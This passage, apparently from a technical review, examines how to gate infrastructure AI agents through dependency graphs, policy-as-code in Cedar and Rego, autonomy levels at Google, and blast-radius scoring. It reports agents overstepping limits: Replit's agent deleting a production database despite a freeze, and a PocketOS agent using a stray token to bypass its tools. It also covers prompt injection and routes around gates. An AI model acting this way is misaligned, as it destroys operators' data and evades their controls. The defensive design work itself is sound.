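Span a2 is a client span in the gateway, and its child a3 is a server span in checkout, so the program draws an arrow from gateway to checkout. It draws an arrow from checkout to payments in the same way, using spans a4 and a5. Databases often produce no spans of their own, so the program draws the last arrow, from payments to the ledger, using the database name that payments recorded on a6. A second trace, from somebody opening a sales report, has a client span in reports with the same database name, so the program also draws an arrow from reports to the ledger.

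The trace of one purchase yields three arrows, from the gateway to checkout, from checkout to payments, and from payments to the ledger. The program repeats this for every trace it receives and counts how often each arrow occurs, which distinguishes a dependency that customers use constantly from one that a single analyst uses on Mondays. To find out what restarting the ledger would affect, it follows the arrows backwards, reaching payments and reports first, then checkout, then the gateway. The map will omit any service that made no traced call in the period.

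A map of whole services can also make the damage look larger than it is. The gateway serves both purchases and product pages, but product pages don't use the ledger. If the program records the function that each span called, it can report that purchases would fail and browsing would not. At Kuaishou, 56.7% of alerts involved more than ten services when engineers traced dependencies between services, but only 36.3% did when they traced them between functions. Without the function-level map, accuracy in identifying the faulty service fell from 88% to 64%. *GALA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an agent guided by a dependency graph ranked the right cause first more often than the best rival based on a language model, by more than 25 percentage points on two test systems.

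With the graph and the other records connected, an agent that proposes restarting the ledger could receive something like this (the figures are invented):

```
ACTION          restart ledger database, PRODUCTION
TIME            Saturday 14:10, sale weekend
DIRECT CALLERS  payments (9,000 calls in the last hour), reports (40)
INDIRECT        checkout, gateway
USER EFFECT     all purchases fail; browsing continues
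DURATION        last restart took 6 min, then 20 min of slow responses
FREEZE          until Monday 08:00; exceptions: duty manager
INCIDENT        payments slow since 13:40; on-call engineer is
                moving traffic to the standby copy since 13:58
ERROR BUDGET    11 of 43 min left this month
CHANGES         none since Thursday
LONG QUERIES    one from reports, running since 13:38
NOT KNOWN       whether the standby copy is up to date
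```

The last few lines of the summary are probably the useful ones. They show that a heavy query started two minutes before payments slowed down, nobody has released new code, and somebody is halfway through another repair. An agent that used these facts would ask the engineer about stopping the query and leave the database running. The summary doesn't force the agent to do this, and experiments would have to test whether agents act more carefully when they have such facts.

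The "not known" line is worth including because agents don't reliably notice missing information on their own. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of their single-action tasks, and three agents still acted in about half of the runs. When they gathered the relevant tool responses into one package, with the record still missing, the number of runs in which the agents acted fell from 23 to 18, 20 to 14 and 23 to 13. Only the last drop was statistically clear.

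### ARBITER

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026), from the University of Toronto, describes the most complete published system of this kind. The system repairs slow services on Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. In Kubernetes, each machine is called a node, each running copy of a program a pod, and the managed set of identical copies a deployment.

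ARBITER's graph has four layers: services, spans, pods and nodes. Fixed links record which span called which, which pod ran each span and which node each pod is on. Other links connect pods that share a node, since a busy pod can slow down its neighbours. The system also keeps a list of recent changes. The graph covers the last ten minutes and at most 20,000 spans, and used about 70 megabytes of memory in testing. When a service misses its response-time target, ARBITER takes the slowest request of the last minute and adds up the time each service spent on it, excluding time spent waiting for other services. The chain of calls that dominates the request's response time is its critical path.

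The planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, doesn't see the graph itself. It receives a short structured record with six fields:

- the symptom, for example a 99th-percentile response time of 504 milliseconds against a limit of 300;
- the critical path;
- the processor use of the pods involved;
- where those pods are running and how busy the nodes are;
- recent changes, for example a new software image 15 seconds ago;
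- the actions the planner may choose from.

The planner can take four typed actions: add one copy of a service, raise its processor allowance by up to a tenth of a core, evict one pod so that Kubernetes places it elsewhere, or roll a deployment back to its previous image. It must also state the target, the expected effect, its confidence and the condition for undoing the action.

ARBITER tells the agent more but also checks every plan with ordinary code, so it is not a pure example of this approach. The code rejects unknown actions, forbidden targets and excessive amounts. Just before execution, it checks the resource quota, whether an eviction would leave too few copies running, how many other repairs are in progress and any maintenance window the operator has set. For the two actions that add capacity, it saves the earlier state and restores it if the pods become unhealthy. Every plan also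 needs approval, although in the experiments a script approved every plan that passed the checks.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran their main tests on a four-node cluster with a sample social network of about 25 services. They compared ARBITER with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds copies of a program when its processor use rises. In the first test they released a faulty image. ARBITER, with its rule-based planner, rolled it back in all ten runs, after about 80 seconds on average. When the fault used a lot of processor time, the autoscaler added copies of the faulty program, up to its limit of five. When the fault only made the program wait, the autoscaler did nothing, and the site handled 183 requests per second instead of the intended 400.

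The second test is closest to the ledger example. The researchers overloaded the node that ran a service called home-timeline, but the slowness appeared at the front end, as it would at the shop's gateway. The rule-based planner and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, working from the same record, each chose home-timeline in all five runs, while the autoscaler never chose it.

This experiment shows reasonably well that a critical path can point to the right service, but it is a weak test of how much context helps a language model. The autoscaler had no access to traces and could act only on the front end, so it could not have succeeded. Another check refused any plan from the model to add copies or processor time anywhere except the service on the critical path, so the five successes came from Sonnet and the check together. Nobody ran Sonnet with the same available actions but no critical path. Choosing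 the right target also did not reliably make the site faster. The median of the 99th-percentile response times was 2.4 seconds with the rule-based planner, 3.1 with the autoscaler and 4.4 with Sonnet. The researchers think Sonnet's slower result is consistent with the extra time for the model call.

The rule-based planner did most of the planning in the live tests, which counts against the claim that rules never cover every case. One replayed case supports it. A program was slow because a neighbour on the same node was using up the processor, with no recent change to explain the problem. The fixed rules did not consult the field that listed the program's neighbours. They scored each option as its confidence minus a fifth of its cost, which gave 0.83 for more processor time and 0.52 for moving the pod, though more processor time would not have removed the neighbour. Three Claude models, given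 the same record, all chose to move the pod and cited the neighbours field. However, the researchers had written that field by hand for this case, and the models chose correctly only after the prompt explained what eviction was for.

Some of the saved records did not include the namespace, the section of the cluster in which to act. The models sometimes guessed at this missing context, filling in "default" or "arbiter". No harm followed, because ARBITER ignores that part of the answer and uses its own setting.

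For the ledger database, ARBITER's record would still be incomplete. Its six fields describe where a problem comes from, and its critical path runs from the front end down to the cause. Damage from a restart spreads the other way, to the services that call the database. The record has no field for how important the target is, who else uses it or whether changes are frozen, and the maintenance window is a check that is not part of the planner's input.

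### Google's time to mitigate

Google has measured how better information affects the way human engineers, rather than agents, handle real incidents. When an alert fires, a read-only system intercepts it and spends about two minutes querying monitoring, logs, recent changes and dependency graphs. It attaches what it finds to the alert, with links to the sources. A further step gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and ways to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this hypothesis reduced the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10% in an A/B test comparing incidents with and without it.

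The paper gives a larger figure, roughly 44%, for dashboards that a model assembles for each incident from the alert, similar past incidents and the relevant runbooks. An incident that used to take an hour would take about 34 minutes. The reduction applies only to incidents that the dashboards support, and the paper does not say whether it comes from a controlled comparison, so the 10% figure is more trustworthy.

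Both results measure speed, not harm avoided. Speed does reflect a little of the harm, because an engineer who restarts the wrong database prolongs the incident and worsens the average. But the average would not show that a quick fix for payments had broken reports, and it leaves out harm from routine work that began with no incident, as at PocketOS. To measure avoided harm, Google could count the actions that engineers or agents proposed and then withdrew after reading the context, and have someone judge how many would have caused an outage.

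## The case for rules checked outside the model

Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent about the code freeze more than once, and the agent deleted the production database anyway. When a freeze exists only in a prompt, the model can misread it, lose track of it in a long session, or conclude that a particular repair doesn't count as a change. A gate is a program between the agent and production that allows or blocks each request based on written rules, regardless of what the model has concluded.

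This argument applies even to careful models. An agent that respects freezes 99.9% of the time still breaks one in a thousand, and a company with many agents may reach a thousand attempts quickly. Attackers can also plant instructions in a log or web page that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) assumes that such attacks will succeed and tries to contain the damage instead of protecting the model's reasoning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds that an attacker can't use prompt injection to override the rules in a rule-checking program, because those rules are outside the model's context.

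People can also test a rule before they rely on it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) suggests running saved requests through a new set of rules before it goes live and listing every request whose answer changes. An engineer could try the same with a new sentence in a prompt, but the results might differ from one run to the next.

### From request to decision

Policy as code means writing operating rules in a formal language that a program can evaluate. With an agent, the process usually goes like this:

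1. The agent proposes an action, such as restarting the ledger database.
2. A gateway, which is the software that holds the agent's tools, pauses the call and builds a structured request. The request states who is asking, what the action is, which resource it affects and what the current context is.
3. A policy engine evaluates the request against the rules.
4. The engine returns allow, deny or escalate.
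5. The gateway carries out the action, refuses it or sends it to a human operator, and records the decision.

The gateway has to look up freezes in the change calendar, incidents in the tracker and approvals in whatever system the manager used to give them, rather than rely on the agent to supply this context. If the agent could write "approved by the duty manager" in its own request, the gateway would be no stronger than an instruction in the prompt.

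Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used engine of this kind. Engineers write its rules in a language called Rego. Other software sends OPA structured data, receives a decision, and is responsible for enforcing it. OPA belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts much of the open-source software behind cloud services.

According to Open Policy Agent (OPA), outside systems can push facts such as a freeze into its engine, or the engine can pull them, either at the moment of the decision or separately. If the engine queries the calendar for each request, the answer is current, but the gate can't decide properly when the calendar is down. If the calendar sends a copy every ten minutes, the gate keeps working during an outage, but it may miss a freeze declared five minutes ago.

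Cedar is a smaller language that AWS created and released as open source. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. According to Cedar's documentation, a request fails unless at least one rule permits it, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS used automated reasoning, which checks a mathematical proof by computer, to show that Cedar's engine has these properties. The override is useful when several teams write rules, because a permissive rule from one team can't cancel a prohibition from another.

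Cloud companies now sell gates for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against rules written in Cedar. Security and operations teams can change the rules without touching the agent's code.

### A freeze rule for the ledger database

Suppose the online shop ranks the ledger database as tier 0, its most critical level, and the reports service as tier 3. The shop wants to stop agents from restarting tier 0 services during a freeze, unless there is an open incident and a person has approved the restart. In Cedar, the shop could write:

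```
permit (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.tier == 0 && context.freeze
}
unless {
  context.openIncident && context.humanApproved
};
```

The first rule allows agents to restart services in general. Without it, Cedar would deny every restart. The second rule is the freeze. It applies when both conditions after "when" are true, except where both conditions after "unless" are true as well. Here are three requests from the Saturday of the sale:

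| Request | Tier | Freeze | Open incident | Approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10, restart the ledger database | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| 14:30, restart the ledger database | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 14:10, restart reports | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |

The "permit" rule matches all three requests, so the decision depends on the "forbid" rule. At 14:10 the ledger is tier 0 and the freeze is on, so the "when" conditions hold. Payments is slow and the incident is open, but nobody has approved a restart, so the exception fails and the engine denies the request. By 14:30 the duty manager has approved the restart. The exception now holds, so the "forbid" rule no longer matches and the engine allows the restart. In the third request the tier is 3, so the "forbid" rule does not match.

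The third decision is probably good, because restarting the reports service may end the heavy query that is slowing the ledger. But the rule would produce the same decision even if payments depended on reports, because it uses only the rank of the service the agent wants to restart. A gate could instead use an estimate of the total damage.

This rule can also let through a restart that the manager hasn't approved. Cedar's security guide explains that the engine ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error. If the gateway leaves `humanApproved` out of the request because the manager hasn't answered yet, instead of setting it to false, evaluating the exception causes an error. The engine then skips the "forbid" rule, and the "permit" rule allows the restart.

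Cedar's remedy is a schema, which declares the fields every request must contain and the type of each. A validator checks the rules against the schema in advance. Rules that pass don't cause such errors if the requests also follow the schema, so the shop would have to reject any request with a missing field before evaluating it.

Rego has a similar trap. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to a missing value is "undefined", and a rule that contains one doesn't fire, even if the expression tests whether two things are unequal. Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025) unintentionally give an example in *ARPACCINO*. They asked their system, in which a language model writes Rego rules, to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores, and it wrote a rule that denies a machine if its core count is not 4. A machine with no core count in the plan would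 pass.

Rego rules can return any value, so the shop can avoid the trap by making escalation the default. These rules apply only to restarts that an agent requests:

```
package agent_restart

default decision := "escalate"

decision := "allow" if input.tier in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

decision := "allow" if input.freeze == false

decision := "allow" if {
  input.open_incident == true
  input.human_approved == true
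}

decision := "deny" if {
  input.tier == 0
  input.freeze == true
  input.open_incident == false
}
```

The engine now allows a request only if a rule explicitly permits it. If the approval or the freeze status is missing for a tier 0 service, and no other rule decides the request, it goes to a person. The first request in the table also changes from "deny" to "escalate", which is better for the shop because the duty manager learns that the agent is waiting. Rego returns an error if two rules produce different decisions for the same request, so the conditions for "allow" and "deny" must never overlap, and in this policy they don't.

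Mohsenzadegan and colleagues formalize this kind of three-way decision and add a requirement for evidence. For a proposed action *x*, the decision is:

- deny, if any matching rule denies *x*;
- review by a person, if no rule denies *x* but a matching rule asks for review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches at all;
- allow, otherwise.

The evidence must be the right type. If a rule requires an approved change record, no number of other documents can replace it, and an expired record doesn't count. One part of this gate is learned from data: a small statistical model that scores whether each document is authoritative, current and signed. A good score only makes a document acceptable as evidence and can't authorize an action by itself.

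On 60,000 synthetic cases, the system gave the right answer 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. The researchers also built 150 cases from EU and Austrian regulations, and two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. On these cases, though, the rule engines were more conservative than the people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human answers. Where a case calls for judgement, fixed rules may avoid dangerous approvals partly by referring more cases to people.

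### OpenKedge

A decision on an agent's request is of limited use if the agent can then do something slightly different. OpenKedge (He and Yu, April 2026) therefore grants only temporary, narrow permissions. The agent submits a proposal, such as shutting down one virtual machine, and never calls the cloud provider directly. The system looks up what depends on the machine and how much traffic it is receiving, then applies Cedar rules to approve, reject or escalate the proposal. Cedar can only allow or deny, so OpenKedge marks certain rules as requiring escalation to a person.

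An approval produces a contract *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* the resources it may affect and *T* the time at which the permission expires. AWS then issues temporary credentials that work only within those limits. If the agent tries to delete a different machine partway through, AWS rejects the request. OpenKedge also keeps a log that links each proposal to its context, the decision and the outcome, so an investigator could see what information the gate had when it approved a bad action. The public accounts of the Replit, Amazon and PocketOS incidents don't include such a record.

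He and Yu give the example of a Cedar rule that forbids an agent to change a record if a human changed it within the last hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. At the shop, the on-call engineer began moving traffic to the standby copy of the ledger at 13:58. A rule of this form could keep a low-trust agent away from the database until 14:58. But an agent with a score of 0.9 could still restart it, and a good record on earlier tasks doesn't show that the agent knows about the engineer's work.

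When two proposals conflict, the system computes a priority for each:

priority = α × (authority of the proposer) + β × (trust score of the proposer).

The operator chooses the weights α and β. Proposals that are too old lose, whatever their priority, and a tie goes to a person. In one test, a human and an agent proposed opposite changes at the same time, and the human's proposal won.

The infrastructure tests were two small simulations. In one, an agent proposed deleting a virtual machine that it believed was unused, although other systems depended on it. In the other, an agent proposed reducing capacity at peak traffic. OpenKedge blocked both proposals. Checking a proposal against the rules took 11 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write one. Repeated runs of the same 10,000 proposals gave identical decisions.

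These results show that the mechanism works when someone has written a suitable rule and the dependency is recorded. They don't show how often either condition holds on a real system, or how many useful changes the same rules would block. He and Yu list the need for hand-written rules as a limitation, because people have to foresee a danger before they can write a rule for it.

### Translating written instructions into rules

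Most organisations already have operating rules in prose, and turning them into code by hand is slow. In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera published a way to automate this. Their program first builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reads the agent's instructions and the organisation's policy documents and drafts Cedar rules. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second language model compares the draft's meaning with the original text. Both checks return any problems they find to the first model, which tries again.

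Mondl and colleagues tested this on an agent that works with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules. Another research group had written the policy with help from a language model and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of the agent's earlier runs through their translated rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the setup. On tasks designed to provoke violations, they would have blocked 100%.

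These figures don't distinguish a good gate from one that makes the agent useless, because a single rule forbidding all changes would also have scored 100%. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy the rules enforce, not whether the agent could still do its job. Two of the rules fired 416 times each, more than any others. One requires the agent to restate the patient before a change, and the other requires confirmation of the change. A live agent might have met both requirements and carried on, which a recording can't do. The test does suggest that automatic translation can cover more of a policy than the 23 rules coded by hand, but that comparison is not entirely reliable because another model had also copied constraints into Cedar from the earlier group's code.

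Mondl and colleagues learned from field tests that rules that block too much can lead developers to switch off the protection altogether. Their second model is meant to catch such rules by checking whether a draft fits the purpose of the original instruction.

A person still needs to read the result. Romeo and colleagues point out that OPA's built-in check tests only whether a rule is well formed, so their system asks an expert to accept or reject each rule before it takes effect. An expert reading the four-core rule would have to notice how it handles a machine with no core count, which is easy to miss.

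Cedar also evaluates each request separately, without a record of earlier actions, so it can't enforce "no more than one restart an hour" or "do a dry run first" on its own. An agent at the shop could restart the standby copy of the ledger and then the main copy, because each request might be acceptable alone. To prevent this, the gateway usually keeps the history and includes it in the request. OpenKedge's 3,600-second rule works this way, because the system supplies the time since the last human change as a field. Mondl and colleagues plan to add rules about the order of actions and a record of past decisions that the engine can check.

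### Google's gateway

Google's agents had very little freedom at first. In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria explained that the agents typically couldn't change production and needed a person's approval for anything beyond a sandbox. Llamas said that an agent that decided to drain every data centre at once would simply do it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a later arrangement, in which a gateway determines which changes agents can make on their own.

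The arrangement has five levels of autonomy:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the action | Handles incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

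An agent starts at a low level and moves up for particular, well-defined situations. To reach L3, it has to match, at a statistically significant rate, the repairs that human experts have confirmed as correct for past incidents. The match has to be exact, so "roll back" doesn't count unless the agent names the right program and version. Google's main incident agent, AI Operator, currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

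AI Operator can't run commands directly on production. It sends its proposed repair to the gateway, which Google calls Actus. The gateway offers a limited list of repairs, such as moving traffic away or adding capacity, and turns the agent's choice into a specific plan. It then performs the dry run and the other checks that the ledger example drew on, and assesses the risk from current conditions such as the error budget and the time of day.

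If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway lowers the request from L3 to L2. The plan stays the same, but a person must approve it. This is more flexible than the shop's freeze rule, which works only if someone has put the sale in a calendar. Google's gateway could let an agent restart a database on a quiet Tuesday night and require approval for the same restart on Saturday afternoon, when three-quarters of the month's error budget has been used.

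Google requires a dry-run mode in every system that an agent may use. For some actions, a dry run shows nearly everything that matters, such as which files a command would delete. It may show less for a restart. A simple dry run of the ledger restart would correctly report that one database will stop and start again, but it would omit checkout and the gateway because the command doesn't change them.

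After the action, the gateway checks whether the repair worked. Engineers can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents. They don't report how often the gateway lowered a request to L2, how often human reviewers then rejected it, or how many harmful actions passed every check. The paper therefore gives good evidence that a large company considers such a gate practical, but little evidence of how much harm it prevents. ARBITER has a smaller gate of the same kind, which checks quotas and maintenance windows, and how much harm that gate prevents is also unknown.

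### False inputs and ways around the gate

A gate applies its rules to the facts it receives and can't detect when one is wrong. If the catalogue lists the ledger as tier 3, the freeze rule lets the restart through every time. Even a correct record can cause a mistake. Haria recalled that the tools used by Google's agent returned times in different time zones. Experienced staff knew about this, but the agent lacked that information. A gate that reads "freeze until Monday 08:00" in the wrong time zone would open hours early or late. Google fixed the mismatch by wrapping each system so that they all reported times in the same zone.

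The same false record could also mislead an agent that had it in its prompt, though a capable agent might notice that a "tier 3" database is handling thousands of payments an hour, which a simple rule would not. A stronger argument for gates is that they can ask a person when facts are missing or expired, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system does. This doesn't catch records that are present and unexpired but wrong.

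An agent may also reach production by a route that the gate doesn't cover. AWS promises to check every action that goes through its gateway, regardless of how the agent works internally. But the agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file and used it to call the hosting company directly, so a gate on its approved tools would not have caught the call.

The remedy is to give production credentials only to the gateway. Google forbids its agents to use their developers' standing permissions, and OpenKedge issues a credential only after an approval. Bypassing the gateway then requires a leaked credential, which is less likely but, as PocketOS learned, not unusual. This part of the case for gates depends on limiting what the agent can do.

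An agent could also bypass a rule without a stray token. The shop's rule covers an action called "restart", but an agent could get much the same effect by reducing the number of running copies to zero and then raising it again. This is a common way to restart a program, so an agent might do this without trying to evade the rule. Cedar's default helps because it denies any action that no rule permits. If the shop permits agents to change the number of copies, though, it would still have to notice that they could set the number to zero.

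### When the gate itself fails

A well-known failure of such a check happened before infrastructure agents existed. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook ran a command to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command took down every connection in it. Facebook (2021) explained that it had a tool to audit commands and prevent such mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this command.

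A safety feature then spread the damage. Smaller Facebook sites answer DNS queries, which turn a name such as facebook.com into a network address. A site that can't reach the data centres is treated as having a faulty connection and withdraws from the internet. With the backbone gone, they all withdrew, so nobody outside could find the servers even though they were still running.

The command was only meant to measure something, so it may have sounded as harmless as the Prisma "diff" command. But Facebook's tool did cover the command and still failed, which is a more serious problem for this view.

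Communications of the ACM reported that outside experts did not regard the audit bug as the main cause. Johnny Young, a security expert from IBM's cloud division, was alarmed that the tool could be a single point of failure. He also argued that, if Facebook's explanation was accurate, the network's design let one command bring down everything. On this reading, the audit tool was compensating for a system that should never have accepted the command. Google has adopted a similar principle for its agents, requiring that the tools beneath the gateway be unable to take down production alone, whoever calls them.

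One reply is to make the gate's code more reliable. Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the model behaves as intended. They also run automatic tests that compare the model with the engine people actually use. This makes a bug in the engine much less likely. The proofs and tests don't cover the shop's code for building requests, or a rule that is itself wrong. According to Cedar's documentation, the people who write the rules are responsible for making them correct.

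Another reply is to check more than once. CNCF's *Why Kubernetes policy enforcement happens too late* (2026) argues that a single check becomes a bottleneck and makes problems harder to fix, because people discover them at the last moment. It recommends spreading checks across the process, starting with the review of a proposed change. An agent could run the freeze rule while it is still planning, before working for an hour on a repair that it can't carry out. The final check is still necessary because a freeze can begin during that hour. Running the same rule twice adds little protection against a bug in the engine, which would require a second check in separate software.

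Operators also have to decide whether a gate that stops working should let requests through ("fail open") or block them ("fail closed"). In a guide to securing its policy engine for Kubernetes, Kyverno (2026) warns that strong rules are not enough if the check fails open, permissions are too broad or exceptions get little scrutiny. Mondl and colleagues chose to fail closed, which puts safety ahead of availability.

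Failing closed is the safer choice for most agent actions, but Facebook's recovery shows how it can delay a repair. The outage broke the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate, so they had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. Facebook concluded that the everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. If the shop ran its policy engine on the same machines as payments, one fault could take down both, and the gate would then block an agent that had the right repair.

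The shop can reduce this risk by running the engine elsewhere and giving engineers an emergency route that skips it. But the agent must not be able to use that route, or it becomes another way to bypass the gate. Google gives each agent an identity distinct from any person's, so its systems can reserve some actions for people. An agent that works under a developer's login, as many coding agents do, would have all of that developer's access, including the emergency route.

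## The case for estimating the damage of each action

The shop's freeze rule uses a rank and a calendar entry to decide whether an agent may restart the ledger database, but neither measures how many purchases would fail. During a freeze, the rule would block the restart even on a quiet night with a working standby copy, when it might harm nobody. The rule also allows restarts of low-ranked services that payments may depend on. The argument for estimating damage is that every fixed rule makes both mistakes, because an action's harm depends on the state of the system at the time. A program should therefore predict the effect of each proposed action and use that prediction to decide whether to allow it.

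The clearest evidence comes from network repair. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) examines a large cloud provider's automated troubleshooting guide, which disables a link that drops packets if at least half of the switch's upward links are healthy. In a simulation based on real incidents, one link was losing about one packet in 100,000. Disabling it pushed traffic onto the other links, and the 1st-percentile connection (slower than 99% of the others) got 3.6 megabits per second, compared with 14.2 when the faulty link was left on. If the link had been losing one packet in a hundred, disabling it might have been the best choice.

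A second link then failed in the simulation. The guide listed no response to the resulting congestion, and the 1st-percentile speed fell to 2.7 megabits per second. The best repair was to turn the first faulty link back on, which returned the speed to 14.2. This repair would be hard to write as a rule in advance because it is right only for some combinations of loss rate, traffic and remaining capacity.

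Namyar and colleagues built a system called SWARM that compares candidate repairs for network failures. It generates many samples of plausible traffic and of the routes that traffic could take, estimates the speed of every connection under each candidate, and ranks the results. The candidates can include doing nothing. SWARM only has to rank them correctly, so it can use rough estimates and finish within minutes. The repair it picked was at most 9% worse than the best one for common failures, and at most 29% worse for more complicated failures.

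Predicting the risk of each change can also replace a blanket ban on changes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes a language model, fine-tuned on the company's own data, that scores each code change for its chance of causing a serious incident. During a partner event in 2024, Meta's engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with what the company calls minimal impact on production. Meta doesn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't compare the result with a freeze. The model covers code changes, while Meta's models for configuration changes, which are closer to what an infrastructure agent does, are at an earlier stage.

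### Which way damage travels

Errors and delays spread from a service to its callers, against the arrows of the dependency graph, because a caller has to wait for the service it calls. When payments writes a transaction, it holds a connection and some memory until the ledger responds. If the ledger is restarting, payments either gets an error or waits until it times out, while checkout and the gateway wait for payments.

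*eIRWR* (2026), which presents a method for finding the cause of a failure, simulates incidents by marking a service that others call as faulty and passing a fault signal backwards to its callers. Each caller *i* of an affected service *j* receives γ × *w* times the signal at *j*, where *w* is the weight of the arrow from *i* to *j* and γ is a constant. If γ is below 1, the signal fades at every step, so the gateway is affected less than payments.

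Excess load and errors travel in opposite directions. *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications* (2021) describes a diagnosis tool that treats slow responses and errors as spreading from a service to its callers, but abnormal traffic as spreading from callers to the services they call. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a large example from 29 September. A routine deployment in Sweden cleared one service's caches at a busy time of day, and two bugs made most lookups skip the cache. The service that handled those lookups received about 20 times its normal traffic and ran out of network connections. Its health check needed a database connection, so an automatic system judged the overloaded copies unhealthy and restarted them, leaving fewer copies to handle the same load. Customers had trouble for almost six hours.

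An estimate therefore has to include both the services that call the target of an action and the services the target calls. If an agent restarted payments, and payments then had to refill a cache from the ledger, the refill could harm the ledger too, and an estimate that included only callers would leave out that damage.

### GuardedAct's blast-radius sum

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into GuardedAct, a gate for agents. A language model receives a diagnosis, the dependency graph and recent measurements, and returns a ranked list of candidate repairs, limited to five typed actions: restart, drain, traffic shifting, rate limiting and configuration rollback. GuardedAct then tries each candidate on a simulated copy of the system before anything reaches production.

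The copy consists of stubs, small stand-in programs connected in the same way as the real services. Each stub replays the last five minutes of measurements from its service. The simulator applies the action to the target's stub, passes the effects along the graph for 60 simulated seconds, and records changes in response time, errors and traffic. It then calculates the blast radius *B* of action *a*:

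B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a), summed over every service s within d steps of the target.

The weight *w* is the service's request rate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. GuardedAct describes *p* as the probability that the action degrades the service, but measures it as the share of the simulated period during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded while its 99th-percentile response time is more than 50% above its starting level, or its error rate is more than five percentage points above its starting level. Cai and colleagues set *d* to 3 because effects beyond three steps made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study.

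For the ledger, 60 seconds would be too short. In the invented summary that the agent received earlier, the last restart took six minutes and left the database slow for another 20. Suppose the shop simulates about 50 minutes, so that those 26 minutes are roughly half of the period, and gets these (also invented) results for a restart:

| Service | Weight | Share of time degraded | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
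| Ledger database | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Payments | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Checkout | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Reports | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| Gateway | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.595 |

The gateway is three steps from the ledger, so a limit of two would have left it out. The total also depends heavily on how long the gateway counts as degraded, because the gateway has the largest weight. If the gateway failed for as long as checkout did, *B* would be 0.895.

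Cai and colleagues define the affected services as those "reachable" from the target, but they don't specify which way the arrows point. In the shop's graph, arrows point from the caller to the called service, so nothing is reachable from the ledger. A program that followed them forwards would count the database at most and return 0.175 for an action that stops all purchases. The figures in the table come from following the arrows backwards, from each service to its callers.

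Traffic is a convenient weight because every monitoring system records it, but it is a poor measure of importance. A payroll service that runs only on the last day of the month would have a weight near zero on all other days, so an agent that broke it on the 29th would get a misleadingly small *B*. Service criticality would be a natural correction, but the formula has no term for it. The sum also depends on a complete graph, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because unrecorded callers contribute nothing.

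### The rollback-confidence score

GuardedAct combines the blast radius with a reversibility score *r*, which depends only on the type of action. Cai and colleagues set the five values using 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand:

| Action | r |
|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 |
| Drain | 0.20 |
| Restart | 0.10 |

The rollback confidence of an action is

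RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a)),

where *Bmax* is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the current incident. GuardedAct carries out an action by itself if *RC* is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

Suppose the model proposes two repairs for the shop: restarting the ledger, with *B* = 0.595, and rolling back the configuration of payments, with *B* = 0.06. *Bmax* is then 0.595. The restart scores 1 − 1 × 0.90 = 0.10 and goes to a person. The rollback scores 1 − (0.06 / 0.595) × 0.10 = 0.99 and runs immediately. Both decisions are sensible for safety. But the rollback probably won't help, because payments slowed down on Saturday and nobody has changed anything since Thursday. A harmless repair of the wrong thing passes this gate easily, which Cai and colleagues list among its limits.

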